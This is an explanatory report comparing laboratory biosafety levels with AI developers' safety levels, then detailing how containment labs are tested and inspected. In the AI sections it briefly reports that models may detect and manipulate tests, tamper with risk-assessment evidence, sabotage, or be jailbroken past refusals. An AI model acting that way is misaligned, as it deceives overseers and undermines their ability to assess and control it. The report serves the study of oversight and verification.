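# What an inspector can confirm about a containment laboratory and about an AI model's safety level

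## What biosafety levels and AI safety levels claim

A biosafety level is one of four graded sets of containment requirements, BSL-1 to BSL-4, for laboratories that handle microorganisms and toxins. Containment is the equipment, building features and procedures that keep a pathogen away from workers and the outside world. An AI safety level is a developer's classification of an AI model by the dangerous things it could do or help someone do, together with the safeguards the developer says it will apply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, borrowed the idea from biosafety in 2023 and abbreviates its levels as ASL. Whether inspectors, who already visit containment laboratories, could do the same job at an AI company depends first on what people claim when they assign each kind of level.

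### The four biosafety levels

The American reference text is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes with the National Institutes of Health. It is a set of guidelines, though US regulators and research funders expect laboratories to follow it. Each biosafety level combines primary barriers, secondary barriers and work practices. Primary barriers stand directly between the worker and the organism, such as gloves, respirators and the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps contaminated air away from the worker. Secondary barriers are parts of the building, such as doors, ventilation and the autoclave, a steam steriliser for waste. Work practices are what people do, from washing their hands to limiting who comes in.

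At BSL-1, staff work on an open bench with organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and the room needs little more than a sink. BSL-2 is for organisms that cause human disease, typically through a needle stick, swallowing, or a splash to the eyes or mouth. The laboratory restricts entry and posts biohazard signs, and staff do any work likely to create splashes or airborne droplets in a biosafety cabinet.

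BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. According to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* from ABSA, the biosafety profession's association, staff at this level open live material only inside a cabinet. They enter through two self-closing doors in a row, and a ducted ventilation system draws air into the laboratory. BSL-4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which often kill the people they infect. According to *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*, a guide to the manual's previous edition from the training company SafetySkills, BSL-4 staff either use a class III cabinet, which is gas-tight with gloves built into its wall, or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply, kept at positive pressure so that air leaks out through any tear. The laboratory occupies its own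 building or a completely isolated zone with separate air intake and exhaust.

A biosafety level applies to a laboratory and the work done in it. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls the phrase "Level 3 organism" a category error, and usually a sign that someone has skipped the risk assessment. Organisms are classified separately, by risk group. A laboratory chooses its biosafety level by considering both the organism and the procedure, so the same bacterium can call for different levels. The manual allows BSL-2 for some handling of patient samples that may contain the tuberculosis bacterium, but recommends BSL-3 for culturing it.

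### How Anthropic borrowed the scheme, and what it uses now

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels for later. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI-policy research institute GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level.

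In that first version, "ASL-3" could mean a model or a set of safeguards, much the same confusion as in "Level 3 organism". Anthropic removed this ambiguity in October 2024 by using ASL only for a group of technical and operational safeguards. It introduced a new term, the capability threshold, for the degree of dangerous ability at which the company would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this usage, in which a capability threshold corresponds roughly to a risk group and an ASL to a biosafety level.

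The safeguards look quite unlike a laboratory's. In 2024, Anthropic described four planned layers of ASL-3 protection against misuse. Access controls would fit the protections to the type of user. Separate AI models called classifiers would scan prompts and answers as they appeared and could interrupt a reply. Slower monitoring would look for threats afterwards, and a response team would patch new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its own refusals. A longer list of measures was meant to prevent theft of the model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. These included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

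On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite. The latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and no longer has a ladder of levels. It has four thresholds:

- a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential;
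- a model that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon of that kind;
- AI systems with so much access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with grave and irreversible effects;
- AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams, with AI research as the field that Anthropic tests for now.

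For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its old promise to pause has become conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor in building a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise for when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

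Anthropic still uses the term ASL for safeguards that already protect existing models. For future abilities, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now asks developers to make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. An inspector can tick off a list of controls but has to judge an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's own analysis of the threats is sufficient.

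### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades each model separately in several areas of risk. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment for a High model and already during development for a Critical one. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides.

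OpenAI has used its upper grade, Critical, since the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it graded Astra Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, uses Critical Capability Levels. Each one marks an ability in a particular area, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. The company ties these levels to security for the model's weights and to a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. So none of the three developers now rates a model with a single number, and "level 3 model"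 is as imprecise as "Level 3 organism" is in biology.

### Five claims that an inspector could test

A laboratory director who calls a suite BSL-3 asserts that the rooms have certain features and that people work in them in certain ways. Whether this is true doesn't depend on which pathogens, if any, are stored there. An AI developer that places a model at a safety level asserts both that the model has, or lacks, some dangerous ability and that the safeguards are sufficient for it. Either assertion can be wrong independently of the other. For example, a developer that underestimates its model may choose weak safeguards and run them perfectly. Biologists also have to judge the hazard, but they do so in a separate risk assessment, and for familiar pathogens they can draw on a long record of human infections.

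Both kinds of level come apart into five claims, and each needs its own sort of evidence.

| Claim | In a containment laboratory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard's identity | The organism in use is the one on the laboratory's records | The model in use is the one that the developer tested |
| The barrier's state | Cabinets, filters, doors and airflow work as designed | Classifiers, access controls and protections for the weights are running |
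| Daily practice | Staff follow the procedures for the level | Staff follow the company's rules on testing, access, monitoring and response |
| The hazard's severity | The organism is no more dangerous than the risk assessment assumed | The model's abilities lie where the developer says, relative to the threshold |
| The barrier's strength against someone who wants to defeat it | The laboratory would stop a thief or a malicious insider | The safeguards would stop a determined user, a thief or the model itself |

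Identification can go wrong in both fields. Someone can mislabel a vial, and a developer can keep training a model after testing it or give it new tools. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and they include internal models only under certain conditions. The August report calls one model "Model 2", and an outside reader cannot match that label to a particular set of weights without the company's help.

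The state of a software barrier may differ from one user to the next, whereas the air flowing into a BSL-3 room protects everyone in the corridor. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so an inspector who saw the classifiers working for an ordinary account would still have to ask about every other route to the model.

Both fields keep similar records of daily practice, such as logs, dates and signatures. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An outsider with the records could have confirmed either lapse. Under version 3.4 Anthropic commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and limits the review to "procedural compliance,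 not substantive outcomes". A clean result would therefore support the claim about practice but provide very little evidence about severity or strength.

Severity is much harder to establish for a model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which nobody can now observe directly. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out its AI-research threshold, as it then stood, for Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic counts the current version of that threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times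 as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The words "or expects" turned out to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR put the speed-up implied by the private report's figures at 1.97, as Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against a crossing by that date. Zinner, quoting the company's 10 November filing to investors, reports that Anthropic then declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company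 had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a day earlier, and did not consider that model to have met the threshold. An inspector cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so she could only examine the forecast, and Anthropic has not made some of its forecasts public.

The two fields differ most in what they claim about strength against an adversary. Biosafety levels deal mainly with accidents, although laboratories also have security rules against people who might steal or release a bacterium. AI safeguards face people who try one phrasing after another until something works, and Anthropic says that it cannot make guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers". A claim of strength must also specify which attackers it covers. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders as well as state-controlled insiders from the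 attackers it covers, so a company could meet the standard and remain open to theft by a skilled employee.

The model itself may also be the opponent. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommendations on sabotage, partly because AI is getting better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic recommends that analysts consider whether those systems have tampered with the key evidence.

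## Measuring a containment laboratory: airflow, filters, cabinets and sealed rooms

Of the five claims behind a biosafety level, the state of the barrier is the easiest to check with instruments. Engineers can watch which way air moves and measure how much of a test mist gets past a filter. In the United States, such tests carry legal weight for laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession the federal government regulates. The regulations require only that containment procedures be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) on BSL-3 laboratories turned that requirement into a minimum set of tests. The program, which the CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, has a separate policy for BSL-4.

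These policies mostly list what a laboratory must show, and for a long time engineers had no common method for showing it. In 2012, Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis, who chaired the committee drafting a national standard, reviewed the available guidance in *Standard ANSI Z9.14*. The United States then had more than 1,350 BSL-3 laboratories and animal facilities. Many with similar functions and risks tested their ventilation differently, and regulators specified the results they wanted but not a method.

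The current standard, ANSI/ASSP Z9.14-2020, sets out methods for testing ventilation in BSL-3 laboratories and their animal equivalents. The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) requires every such laboratory in the university to test to Z9.14 each year. Each site's risk assessment determines which parts of Z9.14 apply and what counts as a pass, so anyone told that a laboratory "passed Z9.14" would need to see that assessment to know what the result means.

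### Which way the air moves

In a BSL-3 laboratory the exhaust fans remove slightly more air than the supply fans deliver. Pressure in the room stays below the pressure in the corridor, so air leaks inward through any gap. The difference is small. Researchers at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, who describe their animal laboratory in *Human Clade 2.3.4.4 A/H5N6 Influenza Virus Lacks Mammalian Adaptation Markers*, kept the room at minus 30 pascals, a difference equal to the pressure under about 3 millimetres of water. They did the experiments inside closed cabinets and isolators at below minus 200 pascals. Air left those units through one set of HEPA filters and the building through another. (A HEPA filter is a high-efficiency filter that traps nearly all airborne particles, including those that carry pathogens.)

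To check the airflow, a tester starts with the indicator at the laboratory's entrance. This may be a dial or digital gauge that measures the pressure difference, or a ball in a tube that the draught pushes to one end. The tester reads it before and after opening the door. The tester can also release smoke near the door and watch where it goes. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification Process and Requirements* (2023), a set of training slides, the laboratory passes if the indicator matches the observed airflow and air moves in the direction the designers intended, usually inward.

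Neither condition includes a number. The regulators set no minimum pressure difference for BSL-3, and they recommend but do not require yearly calibration of the gauges. A pass is therefore good evidence of the airflow's direction but weak evidence of the exact pressure. Smoke and gauges complement each other, because smoke shows the airflow at one crack for a few seconds, while a gauge works all year but measures only the pressure difference between two points.

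### What happens when a fan stops

The laboratory also has to keep its air in when equipment fails. If the exhaust fan stops and the supply fan keeps blowing, pressure in the room rises and contaminated air escapes under the door. Engineers guard against this with an interlock, a control that stops one fan when the other fails. Before a laboratory opens, someone with experience of the ventilation system must cause or simulate the failures and document what the air does. The Federal Select Agent Program names three conditions for BSL-3:

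- **The exhaust fan fails.** If the laboratory has a spare fan, the system must switch to it without pushing air from potentially contaminated rooms into the clean areas around them. If it has no spare, the inward flow must settle into still air, with nothing flowing out.
- **The supply and exhaust fans lose power together.** A laboratory with emergency power must change over to it without a reversal. A laboratory without it must again end up with still air.
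- **Normal power returns.** The fans must restart, or switch back from the emergency supply, without driving air out.

The laboratory passes if no air from its room gets outside the containment boundary. The anteroom, the small space between the laboratory and the corridor, is inside that boundary, which is one reason a brief positive pressure in the laboratory need not be a failure. Suppose the pressure in the laboratory rises 2 pascals above that in the anteroom for three seconds while the fans change over, and the door has a gap a metre wide and a centimetre high. Ignoring friction, air moves through the gap at about 1.8 metres per second, so at most 55 litres enter the anteroom. An anteroom of 10 cubic metres holds 10,000 litres, and the air in it flows back towards the laboratory once the exhaust recovers.

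The other reason is that a gauge measures pressure, and air may hardly move during a momentary change in pressure. If testers see a "brief, weak" positive reading, they may repeat the test with the door shut and judge by which way smoke, or fog from dry ice in water, drifts at the foot of the door. The policy doesn't define "brief" or "weak" numerically, so the decision depends on the tester's judgement and the quality of the record.

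After a BSL-3 laboratory has passed, it need not repeat the failure tests unless something important changes. The changes that call for a new test are:

- replacement of the exhaust or supply fans that serve the containment area;
- replacement of valves or dampers in its ductwork;
- replacement or repair of the ventilation system's control wiring;
- changes to the program logic of the building automation system, the computer that runs the ventilation;
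- structural changes to the rooms;
- addition or removal of biosafety cabinets or fume hoods connected directly to the ducts.

Major problems have the same effect. They include frequent breakdowns, a failed interlock, airflow alarms that don't work, and reversed airflow during normal operation. The 2023 slides also include airflow reversals during real incidents such as a power cut.

Without such an event, a BSL-3 laboratory's evidence about fan failure may be as old as the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification* slides state that yearly fan-failure testing is not required at BSL-3. The University of California includes fan and power failures in its yearly tests anyway.

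BSL-4 laboratories have no such latitude, because the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) for that level requires them to repeat the failure tests every 365 days. The tests cover both supply and exhaust fans, and the laboratory may use pressure records from its automation system to show that airflow did not reverse during the switch to backup power. More kinds of changes also trigger a new test, including any repair to a fan or damper and any event that compromises the containment envelope, the sealed shell around the laboratory.

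### Testing a HEPA filter in place

Manufacturers certify every HEPA filter individually, according to the *Technical FAQ* from ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and ventilation. The certificate covers the filter as it left the factory, but a filter can tear during installation or fit badly in its frame, letting air leak around the edge, so technicians test it again in place.

Technicians release a fine oil mist upstream of the filter, usually poly-alpha-olefin (PAO), and compare its concentration on the two sides. They can take the downstream reading in two ways. A gross probe test measures the efficiency of the whole filter, which must be at least 99.97% for a HEPA filter. In a scan test, the technician passes a probe over the downstream side to find pinpoint leaks in the filter material or around the gasket. *Mesenchymal Stem Cells as Therapeutics Agents*, a review that covers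 cleanroom testing, describes the scan under the cleanroom standard ISO 14644-3. Technicians spread the mist evenly, because a leak where the mist is thin would look smaller than it is, and then scan the filter material, frame and gasket. The usual detector is a photometer, which measures the mist by the light it scatters.

A filter can pass the gross test and fail the scan. For example, a filter might stop 99.99% of the mist but have a pinhole through which another 0.01% of the air passes unfiltered. In total, about 0.02% of the mist would get through, which is within the 0.03% allowed for a HEPA filter. But a probe held under the pinhole would pick up air many times dirtier than that. Manufacturing Chemist's *Common reasons why field certifiers fail accreditation* gives the scan limit for filters in biosafety cabinets as 0.01% of the upstream concentration. Technicians must patch a leaking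 filter if possible, or replace it.

Some laboratories put two filters in series. If a million particles reach a filter that is 99.97% efficient, then on average

1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

get through. If those 300 meet a second filter of the same quality,

300 × 0.0003 = 0.09

get through. One particle would escape in about every eleven such episodes.

The second calculation assumes that the filters fail independently, so that the second stops the same fraction of whatever reaches it regardless of how the first performed. The standards organisation ASTM (2009) uses the same arithmetic in its recommended limits for installed systems, which are a penetration of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for one filter and the square of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, for two.

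The assumption fails if the same event can damage both filters. Suppose each filter has a 1% chance in a given year of being so damaged that it passes 1% of particles. If the filters are damaged independently, the average number of escapes per million particles rises only from 0.09 to about 0.16. If they are always damaged together, 100 particles per million escape in one year out of a hundred, and the average is about 1.1. That is about seven times as many escapes as with independent damage, although each filter is just as reliable.

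*Development of a functional and disinfectable sewage vent high-efficiency particulate air filter* gives an example of a shared cause. The team had fitted two high-grade HEPA filters, chosen according to the World Health Organization's biosafety manual, in the housing of a laboratory's sewage vent. Without active airflow, they could not control the humidity. Moisture wetted the filter material, partly destroyed the seal and frame, and let mould grow on the filter. The team discovered this during qualification testing and redesigned the system to purge it with air.

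Testers can measure both filter stages together, without assuming that the stages are independent. The ASTM method can detect a combined penetration as low as 10⁻⁸ without a separate test of each stage. It would reveal existing damage to both stages, but it could hide a single bad filter. For example, a filter that passes 1% followed by one that passes 0.002% has a combined penetration of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the recommended limit.

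### Certifying a biosafety cabinet, and how often cabinets fail

Most laboratory work with pathogens takes place in class II cabinets, which have an open front. Air flowing in at the front protects the worker, and filtered air flowing down over the bench protects the sample. In the United States, technicians test each cabinet at least once a year to NSF/ANSI 49, the national standard for biosafety cabinets. They measure the speed of the inward and downward flows, watch how smoke moves at the sash (the sliding front window), scan the supply and exhaust filters with the oil mist, and check the alarms. In types B1 and B2, which depend on the building's exhaust, the internal blower must shut down within 15 seconds of losing that exhaust. Lighting, noise and vibration tests are optional.

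The certification report has to give the cabinet's serial number and location, the instruments, the readings and the acceptance criterion for each test, so that an outsider can match the report to the cabinet and check each reading against its limit. Sabai's *Biosafety Cabinet Certification Guide* (2026), from a biosafety services company, calls for a new certification after a filter change, an internal repair or a move. Caltech's *Biosafety Cabinet Certification Quality Control Program* explains that moving a cabinet may break its filter seals. A laboratory may let a certificate lapse if nobody works with select agents in the cabinet, and should put up a sign saying so.

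The results depend heavily on the technician. NSF, the organisation behind the standard, accredits certifiers through a written and a practical examination with a pass mark of 80%. Candidates usually perform the smoke test correctly but often misinterpret the turbulence they see, according to Manufacturing Chemist. Some hold the probe too close when scanning a filter and scratch it, which can cause a leak.

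According to the manufacturer NuAire, factories test every cabinet for leaks and airflow but need not test each one with live microbes. At the yearly certification, the certifier checks that the cabinet still has the right airflow and intact filters, and relies on tests of the original model to show that a cabinet in that condition contains microbes.

The fullest recent data on failures come from China. *Performance evaluation of biological safety cabinets* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,803 yearly test records from 360 class II cabinets at 52 Beijing hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The tests followed Chinese standards, not NSF/ANSI 49. Air had to enter the cabinet at 0.50 metres per second or more and flow down at 0.25 to 0.50 metres per second. Filter leakage could not exceed 0.01%, or 0.005% for the exhaust filter of a type B cabinet.

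Only 70.4% of the records met every requirement. This overstates the danger somewhat, since a cabinet could fail for poor lighting or too much noise. Adding the paper's figures for Chinese-made and imported cabinets gives the results for each test:

| Test | Records that failed (of 1,803) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downward airflow speed | 377 | 20.9% |
| Inward airflow speed | 294 | 16.3% |
| Lighting | 263 | 14.6% |
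| Filter leak | 216 | 12.0% |
| Noise | 83 | 4.6% |
| Air cleanliness | 0 | 0% |
| Smoke pattern | 0 | 0% |

At least 377 records, about one in five, therefore show a fault in airflow or filtration, and the true share is between that and the 29.6% that failed any test. As the bottom row shows, every cabinet passed the smoke test every time, including the 216 with leaking filters and the 294 whose inward flow was too slow.

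About 40% of the records for type B2 cabinets, which send all their air out through a duct, failed the filter leak test, against 7% for type A2 cabinets, which recirculate part of their air. The stricter exhaust limit for type B may explain part of the gap. Cabinets under five years old had about 32 times the odds of passing every test with some margin, compared with the oldest group. Another 378 records passed with at least one reading exactly on the limit.

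The 1,803 records are not independent trials, because each cabinet appears about five times on average. The paper also reports excluding three of 1,835 records, which would leave 1,832, not 1,803. The sample consists of hospital and clinical research cabinets in one city, which may be better equipped than the average in China, and it is weak evidence about American BSL-3 laboratories.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Song and colleagues cite a pass rate above 77% for 160 cabinets in Turkish public health laboratories and one of 17.5% in veterinary institutes in northern China, but standards and maintenance differ too much to rank the two groups. Whistler, Kaewpan and Blacksell's *A Biological Safety Cabinet Certification Program* cites a survey of seven Asia-Pacific countries in which 30% of cabinets were poorly designed, wrongly installed, uncertified or misused. Song and colleagues cite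 what appears to be the same survey as evidence that about 70% met performance criteria. That is a stronger claim than the 30% figure supports, since an uncertified cabinet might work well and a certified one might have developed a leak.

The evidence for whole rooms is more limited. Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis wrote that many BSL-3 laboratories could not meet the recommendation against reversed airflow, and that older ones ran into problems when owners renovated or retested them. That claim does not include a failure rate, and the cabinet figures cannot be used to estimate one for rooms.

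### The pressure-decay test of a sealed room

A BSL-3 room may leak a little, since air leaks inward. A BSL-4 laboratory also relies on a nearly airtight shell. To test the shell, engineers close the airtight doors and the dampers that isolate the filters, and raise or lower the pressure in the room with a fan. They then shut off the fan and use a gauge to record how quickly the pressure difference disappears. If it disappears quickly, there is a leak somewhere in the walls, seals, pipe openings or dampers, and the engineers have to find it, for example with smoke.

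An inspector can convert the pressure reading into a volume of leaked air. Suppose a sealed room of 200 cubic metres starts 500 pascals below its surroundings and is only 250 pascals below after 20 minutes. (These numbers are illustrative, not a regulatory limit.) Atmospheric pressure is about 101,000 pascals, so 200 × 250 / 101,000, or roughly half a cubic metre of air, has leaked in. That is about 1.5 cubic metres an hour. The calculation holds only if the temperature stays steady. Warming the sealed air by 1°C raises its pressure by about 350 pascals, more than the leak in the example, so a room that cools during a test at negative pressure can appear to leak less than it does.

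The Federal Select Agent Program accepts pressure-decay testing for checking a room's shell and its weak points, such as door gaskets and dampers, but does not require it or set a maximum pressure loss. Laboratories must find a pass criterion elsewhere, and Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis point to an appendix in the design standards of the Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service, which gives a procedure for testing walls, floors, ceilings and pipe openings for leaks. According to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a review of the evidence behind biosafety practice, national standards differ significantly on how to measure leaks and how airtight a room must be, and experts disagree about what is "adequate". A report that a room passed its pressure-decay test therefore means little unless it gives the starting pressure, the duration and the permitted loss.

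The result matters most when the room has to replace the cabinet. Large animals such as cows cannot be kept in a biosafety cabinet, so when they live loose in a room, the exhaust filters and the sealed, pressure-tested surfaces act as the primary barrier, according to an account of the current US biosafety manual by Tradeline, a publisher on laboratory buildings.

### The yearly round

Besides the failure tests, the American policies list checks that a laboratory must perform and document before it opens and at least once a year afterwards. The BSL-3 list has eleven checks, and the BSL-4 list is stricter in several places.

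| What the laboratory checks | BSL-3 | BSL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Airflow indicators | Confirm that they match the observed airflow; yearly calibration recommended | Recalibrate every instrument that monitors containment |
| Direction of airflow | Confirm by observation | Confirm in the yearly failure tests |
| Filters | Certify HEPA filters in the ventilation system, if present | Also verify filters on plumbing vents and decontamination systems |
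| Biosafety cabinets | Certify | Certify |
| Decontamination systems | Confirm that autoclaves, waste tanks and similar systems work | Also test them with live organisms or spores at least yearly; check chemical showers |
| Alarms | Check all, including those in the automation system | Check all, including life support and water backflow |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | Find and repair cracks and unsealed openings | Monitor routinely; pressure-decay test optional |
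| Seals and gloves | Check centrifuges and class III cabinets | Also check animal cages and airtight doors |
| Exhaust fans | Check motors and carry out maintenance | Maintain routinely, together with backup power |
| Breathing air | No separate check | Assess the main and backup supplies |
| Emergency showers, eyewash stations and hands-free sinks | Confirm that they work | No separate check |

Many of these checks need little equipment. Staff can check a sink by turning it on and a seal by looking at it, but testing a filter takes a specialist contractor. The exact requirements differ in other countries, though *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, finds that BSL-3 certification commonly covers much the same equipment. Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program mainly mark on a checklist whether the laboratory carried out and documented each item, so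 the quality of the records matters as much as the measurements.

### What the measurements leave out

None of the eleven BSL-3 checks involves watching anyone work. Before the yearly tests, the University of California generally takes a laboratory out of operation, secures the infectious material and decontaminates the rooms. This protects the contractors, but they then measure an empty laboratory. On a working day people walk past the cabinets and open doors. Parks, Hookway and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors*, note that such movements and cross-draughts can affect a cabinet's performance. They compared two class II models under deliberate interference. One passed every test at every airflow setting, while the other failed the standard test at its lowest airflow and protected the operator poorly in every test with interference. A certificate based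 on tests in a quiet room does not distinguish the two designs or show whether a worker reaches in too quickly or blocks the front grille with equipment.

Plumbing and waste treatment get uneven attention. Z9.14 deals with ventilation, so a laboratory with a cracked drain could still meet it. The BSL-3 checklist includes autoclaves, the tanks that sterilise liquid waste, and tissue digesters, which dissolve animal carcasses with chemicals, but it does not list the pipes between the laboratory sink and the treatment tank as a separate item. Staff can check the treatment equipment by reading the cycle records to confirm that the load reached the right temperature for long enough, or by putting a biological indicator, usually a strip of hardy spores, in the load and seeing whether anything survives. The indicator is a more direct test, because the middle of a tightly packed bag may stay cooler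 than the sensor. At BSL-3, each institution decides how often to use one. A pass applies only to loads like those in the original validation, so a tissue digester that works for one weight of carcass may fail with a heavier one.

If a filter starts to leak at a random moment and technicians test it once a year, the leak lasts six months on average before anyone finds it. In Beijing, the 216 failed leak tests imply that many cabinets had been in use with a leaking filter for some unknown part of the preceding year. Yearly testing is the norm for cabinets and exhaust filters, while for cleanrooms ISO 14644-3 suggests retesting installed filters every 24 months. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* found little evidence for the best frequency of recertifying cabinets and exhaust filters. The review also found that researchers do not understand how ageing affects containment buildings, including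 common materials such as silicone sealant, or how an unplanned ventilation shutdown affects containment.

Continuous records can cover part of this gap. A building automation system can log the pressure difference day and night, so a reversal in March can be found before the test in November. The Federal Select Agent Program encourages BSL-3 laboratories to keep such data from drills and real failures, but does not require it. A pressure log would not reveal a pinhole in a filter, because air still flows in the right direction through a leaking filter.

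## Inspecting how a laboratory works: records, procedures and observed practice

To find out whether staff follow the procedures for their biosafety level, someone has to read the laboratory's records, question the staff and, if possible, watch them work. Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program do this at American laboratories that hold select agents. According to the program, the law allows them to enter any registered site at any time without preconditions.

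### Which laboratories the program covers

Whether an organisation has to register depends on what it holds, not on the biosafety level of its rooms. The register contained 230 organisations at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, released in September 2025. Of these, 181 had approval to work at BSL-3 or its animal equivalent and eight at BSL-4.

The list of select agents leaves out some organisms that call for BSL-3, including the tuberculosis bacterium and the ordinary virus that causes COVID-19. It does include some laboratory-made hybrids of that virus with the 2003 SARS virus. A laboratory that grows only tuberculosis bacteria may have to satisfy its funders and its own biosafety committee, but the program's inspectors have no reason to visit.

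Hospital and diagnostic laboratories are another gap, because they can find a select agent in a patient's sample without being registered. They must then report the agent and either register, destroy the sample or send it to an organisation registered for that agent. In 2024 unregistered laboratories reported 23% of the identifications received by the CDC and 44% of those received by the Department of Agriculture.

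Canada's rules are broader. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act generally requires a federal licence for work with any human pathogen in risk group 2 or above, so the Public Health Agency of Canada regulates the country's tuberculosis laboratories. The agency asks for evidence that a high-containment laboratory meets the national standard before granting a licence. The American program also inspects new applicants before they may start work, so the two systems differ mainly in which laboratories they cover. In both countries the laboratory arranges its own physical tests.

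### From notice to visit

CDC inspectors cover agents that threaten people, and Department of Agriculture inspectors cover those that threaten animals and plants. They usually go together if an organisation holds both. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, the CDC carried out 119, the Department of Agriculture 24, and the two together 53. By main purpose, they divide as follows:

| Type of inspection | What inspectors review | Number in 2024 |
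|---|---|---|
| Verification | The parts of a registration most likely to have problems, and often the response to earlier findings | 141 |
| Renewal | All registered laboratories and documents, typically every three years | 24 |
| Amendment assessment | A proposed change, such as extra laboratory space | 15 |
| Maximum containment | BSL-4 laboratories and their documents | 9 |
| New registration | An applicant's laboratories and documents | 5 |
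| Compliance | An organisation's known compliance problems | 2 |

The number of visits between renewals depends on the organisation. The Federal Select Agent Program gives each organisation whose lead agency is the CDC a complexity score, based on criteria such as size, the risk group of its agents, animal work, large-scale growth and past compliance. An organisation that scores 100 or more can expect a visit every year. One that scores less will probably get a single visit between renewals, and one that only stores agents may get a remote inspection instead. BSL-4 laboratories and organisations whose lead agency is the Department of Agriculture are inspected every year.

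In 2024 the program approved 960 registration changes that needed its review, about four per organisation, and 551 of them modified the description of the work. An inspector who comes once between renewals may see quite different experiments from those the last team saw.

For an announced inspection, the program may suggest dates up to six months ahead to the Responsible Official, the person who answers for an organisation's compliance. One or two months before the visit, the lead inspector starts planning which documents to read and whom to interview. In the last few weeks, the organisation uploads its biosafety, security and emergency plans and the certificates for its cabinets and filters. Renewal inspections are always announced. Inspectors may make verification visits with a day's notice or none, in which case they request documents when they arrive.

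Some inspections involve no visit. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Future of FSAP Inspections* (2022), 106 of the 206 inspections in 2021, during the pandemic, were entirely remote, 81 were hybrids of remote and on-site work, and 19 took place wholly on site. The program told laboratories that remote and hybrid inspections were "here to stay". A remote team can read a cabinet's certificate as well as an on-site team can, but it cannot see nearly as well how people use the cabinet.

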